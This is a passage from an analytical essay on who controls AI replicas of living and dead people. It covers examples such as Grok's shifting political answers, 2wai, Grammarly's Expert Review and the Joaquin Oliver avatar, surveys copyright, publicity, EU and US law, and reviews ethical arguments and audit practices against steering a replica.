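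Publishing the prompts made it easier for outsiders to trace such changes, but a prompt's wording is a poor guide to its effects. For example, the Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, told the model to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions, which left unclear how Grok would answer them. Changes to the model itself are even harder to trace. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July 2026 on abortion. Grok 3 rarely took a position when first asked, while Grok 4.3 answered more often, especially when the user was conservative. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had intended this change.

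If the researcher had counted refusals as neutral answers, an average score would have hidden the change. Grok was also the only system in the study whose answers about gun control mirrored the identity the user had revealed while discussing abortion.

Users who disliked Grok's new answers could blame xAI. If the same edits had been made to a replica of a dead politician, she would have seemed to change her mind about gender within a few days, and some listeners would have tried to explain the change by events in her life.

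### Replicas for sale and in politics

Companies and campaigners already offer replicas of real people, with very different amounts of control for the person imitated.

In November 2025 the start-up 2wai, co-founded by the actor Calum Worthy, advertised an app that turns a few minutes of video into a talking avatar. In the advertisement a pregnant woman talks to an avatar of her late mother, which keeps talking to the child as he grows up. The company promised that "three minutes can last forever". Many viewers found the advertisement disturbing. Three minutes of speech is only about 450 words, so unless the family supplies much more, most of what the avatar says has to come from the base model or the company's prompt. HereAfter AI, an older service, interviews people while they are alive and lets relatives ask for the recorded stories, which leaves much less room for steering.

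In 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature that gave users writing advice presented as inspired by well-known authors and scholars, including Stephen King and the late astronomer Carl Sagan. The feature used their names but not their faces or voices, and the company decided both whose names to use and what advice appeared under them. A notice said that the experts had no affiliation with the company and had not endorsed the feature. After writers protested in March 2026, the company let them opt out and then switched the feature off. The journalist Julia Angwin, whose name the feature had used, filed a proposed class action.

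Mark Sewards, a Labour member of the British parliament, worked with the start-up Neural Voice on an AI version of himself, which he launched in August 2025. Constituents could ask it about policy or local problems at any hour. It was labelled as AI, and Sewards had agreed to it and could publicly correct its answers. Voters might still struggle to tell whether an answer is a commitment, a summary of party policy or a guess by the model.

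In the same month, the American journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an avatar of Joaquin Oliver, who died at 17 in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents, who campaign for gun control, had created the avatar and said so. When Acosta asked about gun violence, the avatar recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. An ordinary chatbot might well have said the same, so viewers had no way to tell whether the answer was shaped more by Oliver's own writing, his parents or the base model.

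### Why the cases cannot show how common steering is

These cases became public because someone complained, a court ruled or the creators sought attention. If a model imitating a company's founder privately advised her children to sell, the news would not report it.

Suppose there are N replicas, a share s of them are steered toward someone's preferred answer, and each steered replica has a probability d of being reported in the news. The expected number of reports is N × s × d. With 10,000 replicas, ten reports could mean that 1% are steered and a tenth of those are reported, or that 20% are steered and one in 200 of those is reported. Random audits with access to prompts and training data could distinguish between these possibilities, but counting news reports cannot.

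### What a rule would have to cover

The founder's family would need a rule that covers text-only replicas, protects people who have died, and forbids misrepresenting their opinions. Most existing rules meet only some of these requirements.

| Rule | Text-only replica | The dead | False opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Yes, if it copies protected texts | Usually for 70 years | No |
| California's digital replica provisions | No | For 70 years, if the person's identity had commercial value | Not as such |
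| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | No | For up to 70 years | Not as such |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Mostly | No, only disclosure |
| EU data protection law | Yes | No, unless a country adds its own rules | Partly |
| UK right against false attribution | Possibly | For 20 years | Only through false authorship |
| US defamation and false light | Yes | Generally no | If damaging or highly offensive |

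### Copyright in the training texts

Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. It therefore covers the founder's letters but not her view that the family should keep the firm. Whoever holds a letter owns the paper, but the copyright belongs to the writer and later to her heirs.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that the companies' training of AI models on books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. The judge in the Anthropic case treated keeping a library of pirated books as a separate matter, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The judge in the Meta case said that authors might win with better evidence that AI-written works were harming the market for theirs. That argument could be stronger against a model built to imitate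 one writer, because its output competes directly with her work.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a text to copy it for automated analysis, even for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has reserved that use.

Copyright gives heirs some control over who builds a replica, but it does not ensure that the replica represents the person accurately. An heir who wants to sell an inherited firm could license only the letters that favour a sale, which would make the replica's answers more likely to support one.

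### Name, voice and likeness

Many American states give people a right of publicity, which limits the commercial use of their identity. California's Civil Code covers names as well as voices and likenesses, so it could apply to a company that sells a text-only replica under a celebrity's name. It protects the dead for 70 years, but only if their identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death, so a little-known founder might not qualify.

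The newer rules on digital replicas are narrower. A California law in force since 2025 requires consent to use a dead personality's digital replica in films, recordings and similar works, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. It defines a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of someone's voice or visual likeness, which excludes a chatbot that only writes in the person's style. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices, including simulated ones, to a law that already protected names and likenesses.

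The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas, but it too would cover only voice and visual likeness. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice until 50 years after death. All these laws depend mainly on whether the person consented to the imitation. An operator with permission could still steer what a replica says, and the person who agreed to it would need a contract to control that.

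### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the main European rules on disclosure. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, sound and images in a form that machines can detect. These duties apply whether or not the imitated person is alive.

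The Act has a stricter rule for deepfakes, but its definition covers only images, audio and video. The definition also refers to "existing persons", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers the dead. AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest must also be labelled, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that edited an AI-written column imitating a dead politician might therefore not need to label it.

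None of these duties requires the operator to disclose who chose the corpus or wrote the prompt. The operator of a steered replica could meet all of them with the kind of notice that the Arizona judges found inadequate.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, including through text. The draft would have barred providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives. This would prevent anyone from steering such a replica, but it would also remove any comfort that a faithful one might bring.

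### False impressions of someone's opinions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to text and requires personal data to be accurate, so a living person could object to a replica that gives them political views they don't hold. An operator might reply that the output is plainly a prediction and not a record. The regulation does not protect the dead, although member states can make their own rules about dead people's data.

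The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 contains a rule that fits replicas surprisingly well. It gives people a right not to be falsely named as the author of a literary work, which lasts until 20 years after their death. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark used it against the *Evening Standard*, which had published a parody of his diaries. The newspaper had named the real writer, but the judge found that the name was not prominent enough to stop many readers from being misled. It is less certain that an answer in a chat window counts as a literary work, or that a clearly labelled replica names the person as its author.

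In the United States, a living person can sue for defamation if a false statement damages their reputation. In many states they can also sue over publicity that places them in a false light that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a libel case about invented quotations, the Supreme Court held that a journalist who deliberately alters someone's words has not knowingly published a falsehood unless the change materially alters their meaning. A steered replica can misrepresent a person's views without altering any quotation, since all its sentences are new.

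These claims are hard to apply in the founder's case. The dead generally cannot be defamed under American law, and many people would see nothing offensive in advice to sell a company. A broader ban on false impressions would also conflict with free speech protections. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down on free speech grounds a California law against deceptive AI content in elections.

*Horcasitas* protected against false opinions attributed to a dead man, but it rests on a defendant's right to a fair sentencing, so it doesn't help in a family dispute over a firm. Suppose the founder's son holds the rights to her letters, labels her replica as AI and gives it no face or voice. He could comply with nearly every rule above and still train it only on the letters that favour a sale. If his sister sold her shares because of the replica's advice, she might do better to sue him for misleading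 her than for misrepresenting their mother, but she would still have to prove what he left out.

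## Ethical arguments about who may steer a replica

Even if the law let the founder's son steer her replica toward a sale, most people would think he had wronged someone, though they might disagree about whether it was his mother or his sister. People who argue about replicas often misunderstand each other because they have different wrongs in mind.

### Four wrongs that can come apart

An operator can use a person's texts without consent, attribute views to that person they do not hold, deceive the audience, or exploit people who are attached to that person. These wrongs often occur together, but each can occur alone.

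Suppose an engineer secretly builds a replica of a colleague from her e-mails and talks to it alone. He knows it is a replica, and it states her opinions accurately. Many people would still think she had a complaint. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* bases such a complaint on her autonomy, so she doesn't need to prove that the replica harmed or misrepresented her. The paper distinguishes surveillance, which reveals facts about a person, from simulation, which lets the user interact with a substitute for that person.

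A more accurate replica can make this wrong worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that someone could rehearse a conversation on a good replica to learn how to avoid a subject without the real person noticing, or how to talk that person into something. The researchers' chess models raise a milder version of the problem, because opponents could practise against a copy of a player to beat the player more easily.

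Misattribution can happen despite consent and honest labels. Dennett agreed to his replica, and the team labeled it openly as a replica, but *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports that some outputs were far from anything he would endorse. The team warned readers about this. A company that knew this and still sold the outputs as Dennett's views would wrong him even if he had signed a contract.

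Using a replica can deceive people even when it imitates the real person accurately. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a tutoring company that uses replicas of its tutors to answer e-mails. Suppose a tutor freely agrees to this, and his replica writes exactly what he would have written. Students who think he read their questions are still deceived, and they may be paying partly for his attention.

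*Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a girl with weight problems who talks to a replica of her dead mother. The replica recommends a weight-loss tea. Even if the mother had agreed to the replica and really had believed the tea worked, and the company told the girl that the recommendation was an advertisement, the company would still be using the girl's grief to sell her something.

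A remedy for one of these wrongs may not address another. The mother can consent to the use of her own texts, but her consent does not give the company permission to exploit her daughter. A label lets the audience know that a machine is speaking, but it does not correct a false opinion.

### Permission and labels

The Dennett team recommends getting an author's explicit permission before fine-tuning a model on their copyrighted work or publishing the model's output, at least until the law is settled. The team urges caution about releasing such a model to the public even with the author's permission, and says that anyone who releases one should describe its limitations and label every output as computer-generated. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, one of the ethicists who proposed the P4, says in Sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* that people should always get consent before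 making a personalised model.

A good practical reason to ask an author first is that a fine-tuned model can borrow the author's ideas without repeating any long phrase, so both the author and a plagiarism checker may miss the borrowing. Labels mainly protect inexperienced readers, such as students who ask the model questions instead of reading the books and cannot tell when it is wrong.

Consent is difficult because people give permission before they know what the replica will say. A veto over outputs, like the one Dennett had, would help, but a politician could also use it to approve only flattering answers. People also can't approve outputs after they die, and Strasser and colleagues leave open how much control heirs should have over fine-tuning when they inherit the copyright.

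A defender of permission can reply that people could settle more of the terms while alive. The founder could have said which letters to use, who could change the prompt and which subjects were off limits. If she had ruled out questions about the family's property, her son would have had to break her instructions openly to ask about a sale. Such instructions would help only people who planned ahead, and many patients do not even leave instructions about their medical treatment.

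### Counterfeit people

Dennett himself took a harsher view and wanted to outlaw both creating and distributing machines that pass for people. He called them "counterfeit people", and *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2024) quotes his warning that they are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

A forged banknote harms people besides the shopkeeper who accepts it, because it makes everyone warier of real notes. Similarly, if replicas' answers circulated as people's own words, real letters would become weaker evidence. The founder's son could dismiss a genuine letter opposing the sale as machine-written. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this effect the liar's dividend, and *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) discusses it.

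Dennett could hold this view and help build his own replica without contradicting himself. On the team's account, presenting machine text as a quotation or paraphrase of a real person's position is arguably counterfeiting, and the team did not do that. Dennett suggested to the team that an artist might generate many outputs, choose and lightly edit the best, and present them as original work. The artist would then be responsible for the result. A sentence that might be acceptable as the artist's own idea could still be counterfeit if presented as a quotation from someone else.

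A ban on creating "counterfeit people" looks too broad if it covers labelled memorials and museum exhibits that fool nobody. Danaher and Nyholm note that the term, which is Dennett's, covers all artificial person-like beings, including those that imitate no one in particular. Supporters of a ban can answer that labels can be removed. Bukingolts points out that a screen recording or a change of file format can strip a digital watermark, and with text a user only has to copy the answer and leave out the notice. This is a good argument for holding people responsible when they knowingly pass on unlabelled text, but a weaker one against a replica that never leaves a family's computer.

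### Conditions for a permissible replica

Danaher and Nyholm try to show that an outright ban is unnecessary. They propose five conditions that people with different moral theories could accept, and argue that a replica is permissible if it meets all of them. They do not claim that every permissible replica must meet them all. To test these conditions on the founder's case, suppose that she agreed before her death to a replica for her family.

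| Condition | What it requires | How the founder's son might claim to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | The person knows who is copying them and why, can try the replica before release, and can withdraw | She tried an early version and approved it |
| Positive value | Some benefit that others could recognise | It comforts her grandchildren |
| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with a replica | Every answer carries a label |
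| Mitigation | Appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm | Only the family has access |
| No need for the real person | The situation does not morally require the person's actual presence | The family can discuss money without her |

None of the five conditions directly requires the replica to be accurate, so the son could claim to meet them all while training it only on letters that favour a sale. But Danaher and Nyholm count faulty representation as a harm, so he has to take steps against it. They also say that consent must be renewed when someone plans to change a replica's form or use. If he changed the corpus after her death, her approval of the early version would not cover the new one. Both arguments are convincing, but the family could apply them only if they knew what he had done.

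Danaher and Nyholm judge the Dennett model permissible. They expect mitigation to be the hardest condition to meet in general, because people can copy a digital file as easily as they once copied music, and its creator soon loses control of it. Danaher seems to have the same worry about a replica of himself. In Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, he emphasises how hard the risks are to contain and declines to be duplicated.

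*Digital dybbuks and virtual golems* adapts these conditions to replicas in Holocaust testimony, where a false answer could distort a public record as well as a private memory. *Non-death loss and GenAI* adapts them to replicas of living people whose relatives feel they are losing them, and calls for consent from the caregiver and from either the person represented or that person's surrogate. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* argues that ethical conditions are not enough without enforceable rights and systems that control the data.

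In the most recent proposal, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (2026), Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm and Eric Schwitzgebel, treat replicas as tools for particular contexts rather than seeking one answer for all replicas. They ask whether a use is harmful and whether its risks are proportionate, and they weigh values such as transparency and authenticity differently in, say, medicine and entertainment. This approach fits the founder's case well, because her replica might be harmless when it tells stories at a birthday party and unacceptable when it advises on a sale, even with the same corpus and prompt. But an operator can also exploit the flexibility by describing advice as entertainment.

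### The case for digital doppelgängers

Some ethicists think this debate pays too little attention to what replicas could do for the people they imitate. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) first consider why people want longer lives. One reason is to have more experiences, and they assume that current replicas aren't conscious and so can't help with that. But people also want to finish their work and support those they love, and a replica might partly achieve both.

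Iglesias and colleagues' main example is a novelist who learns that she has Alzheimer's disease when her last book is 80% complete. She fine-tunes a model on all her writing, prepares a detailed outline of the ending and asks her spouse to run the model after she dies. If she would have endorsed the resulting ending, Iglesias and colleagues think it fair to say that she finished the novel through her replica, though in a second-best way.

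Here the person steers the replica herself. A ban on replicas would protect her from misrepresentation, but it would also prevent her from completing her life's work, and she might not think the protection is worth that.

Replicas may help survivors as well. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who used a chatbot resembling her dead mother. She said she used it to refresh her memory of her mother, never to connect with the bot. They suggest that such conversations could help people adjust to a loss and hold on to values they learned from the person who died. They also warn that a replica that repeats one idealised version of the relationship could keep a mourner from adjusting.

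Nobody can ask the novelist whether she endorses the ending, and this is the weak point in her case. Her spouse could run the model ten times and publish the version he likes best. Her outline limits his choice, though, and she could have told him to accept the first complete draft. A note in the book could mark where the model's text begins. The founder left no outline for a sale, so her replica's advice would be based much less on her own planning.

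### Corporate necromancy

Zohny's *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy* (2025) replies to Iglesias and colleagues and uses "corporate necromancy" to mean the commercial control and exploitation of replicas of the dead. Part of the dispute concerns a thought experiment in which a nuclear missile is seconds away. A machine called the Duplicator can make a perfect replica of its user from everything they have written or said, while keeping private material private. Iglesias and colleagues suggest that some people would have reason to use the machine, because parts of their projects and relationships would continue.

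Zohny objects that this example assumes away the main danger, which is that someone will control the replica long after the explosion and the user has no say in who. Companies have already used dead celebrities in this way, as when a commercial made Fred Astaire appear to dance with a vacuum cleaner. Replicas could extend such control to ordinary people and to their beliefs, since a host could make a replica support causes the person opposed.

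Even an honest company would have to update the replica as technology changed, and each update could alter what it says. Encryption would not fully protect the replica, because an outsider could interview it at length and train a copy on its answers.

The length of time matters a great deal. If the chance of serious misuse is h in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one case in t years is

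1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

At a hypothetical risk of 1% a year, the cumulative risk is about 10% over ten years, 39% over fifty and 63% over a hundred. A family might accept the risk for a decade of comfort but reject permanent storage. A deletion date would therefore address part of Zohny's objection, though it would not remove copies that someone had already made.

Defenders of replicas could reply that refusing to make one gives little protection to a person whose texts survive, because anyone can build a replica from them later. This argument is convincing for Dennett, whose books are in libraries, but much less so for a private person whose letters are in a drawer, because making a replica would mean digitising them all and giving them to a company.

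Philosophers also disagree about whether anything can harm the dead. If nothing can, Zohny's argument about the dead person's welfare fails. His concern for the family still applies, because talking with a replica that gradually came to serve a company's interests could change how they remember the person who died.

### Whom people would trust with control

In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 adults in Guangdong, China, about replicas of the dead. Whether participants accepted a replica depended on its purpose, the timing and the mourner's state of mind. They worried about accuracy as well as consent, and were more comfortable with replicas for remembrance than with commercial ones. One participant feared that a replica might not represent the dead person's free will.

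They disagreed about who should control a replica. One wanted to allow only the family to use it, while another thought the user should decide. Some trusted the government more than private companies. One wanted strict review to ensure that a replica's content fitted Chinese values and laws. If a dead grandfather had rejected those values, such a review would itself be directed steering, based on the state's preferences.

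All the participants had university degrees, and they mostly discussed a technology they were imagining. The interviews help identify what people might object to, but 25 are too few to show how common each objection is.

### Four hard cases

A retired teacher builds a replica of herself for her grandchildren, leaving out her pettiest letters and instructing it to be patient and wise. She has consented, and people have always tidied up their lives in memoirs. Voinea and colleagues observe that a replica built from data a person has curated about themselves reflects how that person wants to be seen. The grandchildren may be happy with that if they know about it. But if the replica says she forgave her brother when she never did, he has grounds to complain even though she consented. She could avoid most of the problem by telling everyone that the replica portrays the person she tried to be.

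She might also regret it while she is alive. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that people will compare a tutor with a replica that communicates better than the tutor does, and her grandchildren can compare her with her replica too.

Heirs who remove embarrassing letters may be protecting the dead person, themselves or a stranger the letters mention. Voinea and colleagues imagine a replica of a grandmother that talks to her grandchildren as she once talked to her lovers, which hardly anyone would want. If the founder's love letters also contain her frankest doubts about the firm, the heirs could cut the intimate passages and keep the doubts, or keep everything and restrict what the replica tells each person, as the Duplicator does. An heir who stands to profit from a sale should not make that choice alone. An independent technician could build the replica with and without the letters,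 as in S's case, to show whether removing them affected more than her privacy.

A scholar who weights a replica of Dennett toward his late works would probably get answers about robots closer to his final view. This is reasonable if readers know the replica is meant to represent him near the end of his life, but it would be a poor guide to what he meant in a book from the 1970s. Late views are also not always better considered, since people can change their position out of fatigue or under pressure. The scholar could publish answers from early, late and equally weighted versions so that readers can see any disagreement.

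Advertising is easier to condemn, though a company could fairly argue that it would lower the price of replicas. Lu and colleagues cite a report that custom digital humans in China cost from several thousand to tens of thousands of yuan, and people in their study worried that only the affluent could afford replicas. A lower price might justify showing advertisements beside the conversation, but not having the girl's dead mother recommend the tea. Voinea and colleagues argue that a real parent's influence comes with care and a shared history, which a company's replica only simulates. Even without advertisements, a company that earns more when users talk longer has a reason to make the mother agreeable and slow to end a conversation.

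### What the person would have said

Some such cases can be settled by asking what the person would have said. Danaher and Nyholm discuss a possible replica of the philosopher John Stuart Mill that defends tyranny and the subjection of women, which would clearly be unfaithful to his writings. They consider such a replica insensitive, though perhaps not seriously wrong so long after his death.

The question is less useful when a person was inconsistent. Voinea and colleagues note that a replica of a grandfather trained on his conversations with his grandchild would differ from one trained on conversations with his drinking friends, though both could be accurate. The founder might have favoured a sale in letters to her bankers and opposed it in letters to her daughter, perhaps telling each what they wanted to hear. Whoever assembles the corpus would then decide which of the founder's relationships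 counts most, as with S's messages to her husband and her parents.

The founder might also have changed her mind. If she had lived to receive an offer, she would have read the accounts, argued with her children and perhaps slept on it before answering. The replica can only answer as she was at some earlier date or guess where that process would have led, so the family still wouldn't know what she would have said.

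What she would have said may also differ from what she would have wanted her family to hear. She might have told a friend that her son was unfit to run the firm, but made sure he never found out. An accurate replica could tell him. The standard from Iglesias and colleagues, what the person would have endorsed, handles this case better, but it is harder to check because letters record what people said more often than what they would approve of on reflection.

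Bukingolts takes the stricter view that only the person being imitated has the authority to say how they would respond to new circumstances. On this view, a replica could begin to count as an authorised but incomplete representative if the person consented, had as much control as the operator and received fair pay, but it still could not speak authentically for them. Critics can reply that people often have to guess what someone would have wanted, as relatives do for an unconscious patient.

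Relatives also guess what a person would have wanted, but a relative who says "I think she would have sold" takes responsibility for the guess. When a replica says "I would sell," it is hard to see that anyone guessed. The Dennett team chose its prompt partly because it encouraged the model to speak in the first person, and discarded an answer that described his view in the third person. That made sense for a guessing game, but the third person would be more honest for a family making a decision.

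### Practices that would answer the objections

Operators could do several things to make their choices easier to challenge. None of them can supply an opinion that the person never formed.

The most basic step is to document the corpus. The operator would list every text and how often training used it, along with every omission and the reason for it. Lu and colleagues also suggest disclosing a replica's training sources and limitations. For the founder's replica, such a list would show that her son had left out the letters against a sale. Compiling it could take weeks for a large family archive and could reveal private correspondence, so an independent reviewer might have to hold the full version. The list's accuracy would depend on the compiler's honesty, and even a complete list would not let anyone predict every side effect of the data.

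Fixing the prompt and settings before anyone asks the disputed question would stop the operator from adjusting them until the replica gave the answer the operator wanted. If the prompt contains private details, the operator can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and reveal the prompt later. Anyone could then check that it had not changed. However, honest mistakes become harder to fix, because each correction needs a new public version. An operator could also test thirty prompts in private and commit to the favourite, so it would be safer for someone with no stake in the answer to write the prompt.

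Publishing all outputs would make cherry-picking visible. The Dennett team put all the answers from its test online, though it had discarded one output as potentially offensive. That was understandable, but it shows that even careful researchers may want exceptions. Full publication can also conflict with the imitated person's right to approve outputs, and one solution is to agree beforehand to publish either everything from a session or nothing. Public logs would seriously invade mourners' privacy, and a record that only the family could open would be kinder. Complete logs also give hostile readers plenty of odd sentences to quote, and an operator could still rehearse on an unlogged copy.

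The family could easily test the replica by asking about the sale in twenty ways, including some with opposite premises, and reporting how often the answer changed. If a fraction f of all the wordings in some pool would change the answer, the chance that none of twenty random ones does is (1 − f)²⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 14%. So even if all twenty answers agree, roughly one wording in seven could still produce a different one, and it would take about sixty identical answers to bring that down to one in twenty. Someone also has to choose the pool of wordings. Consistent answers may still be wrong, since training on one-sided letters can make a replica favour a sale however the question is worded.

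Strasser and colleagues advise users to check every output against the author's original work. Linking each claim to dated source passages would make this much quicker, and the family might notice that all the support for selling came from one bad year. Links work better with retrieval than with fine-tuning, and they carry the same privacy risk as Marchegiani's retriever. A link shows only that a passage exists, so readers would still have to judge whether it supports the claim, and they could not see any passages the operator had removed.

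Refusal best respects Bukingolts's point about new circumstances. When the corpus doesn't cover a question, the replica would say so, perhaps after listing what the person wrote on related subjects. It would not advise on a sale that nobody proposed in the founder's lifetime. This severely limits its usefulness, since a replica that declines every new question is little more than a searchable archive. Refusal also gives the operator another way to steer the replica. An operator who wanted a sale could let the replica answer when four letters support one, but have it refuse when four letters oppose one. A reviewer could check for this by asking about subjects on which the founder's letters are clearly for or against, and comparing how much evidence the replica needs before it says yes with how much it needs before it says no.
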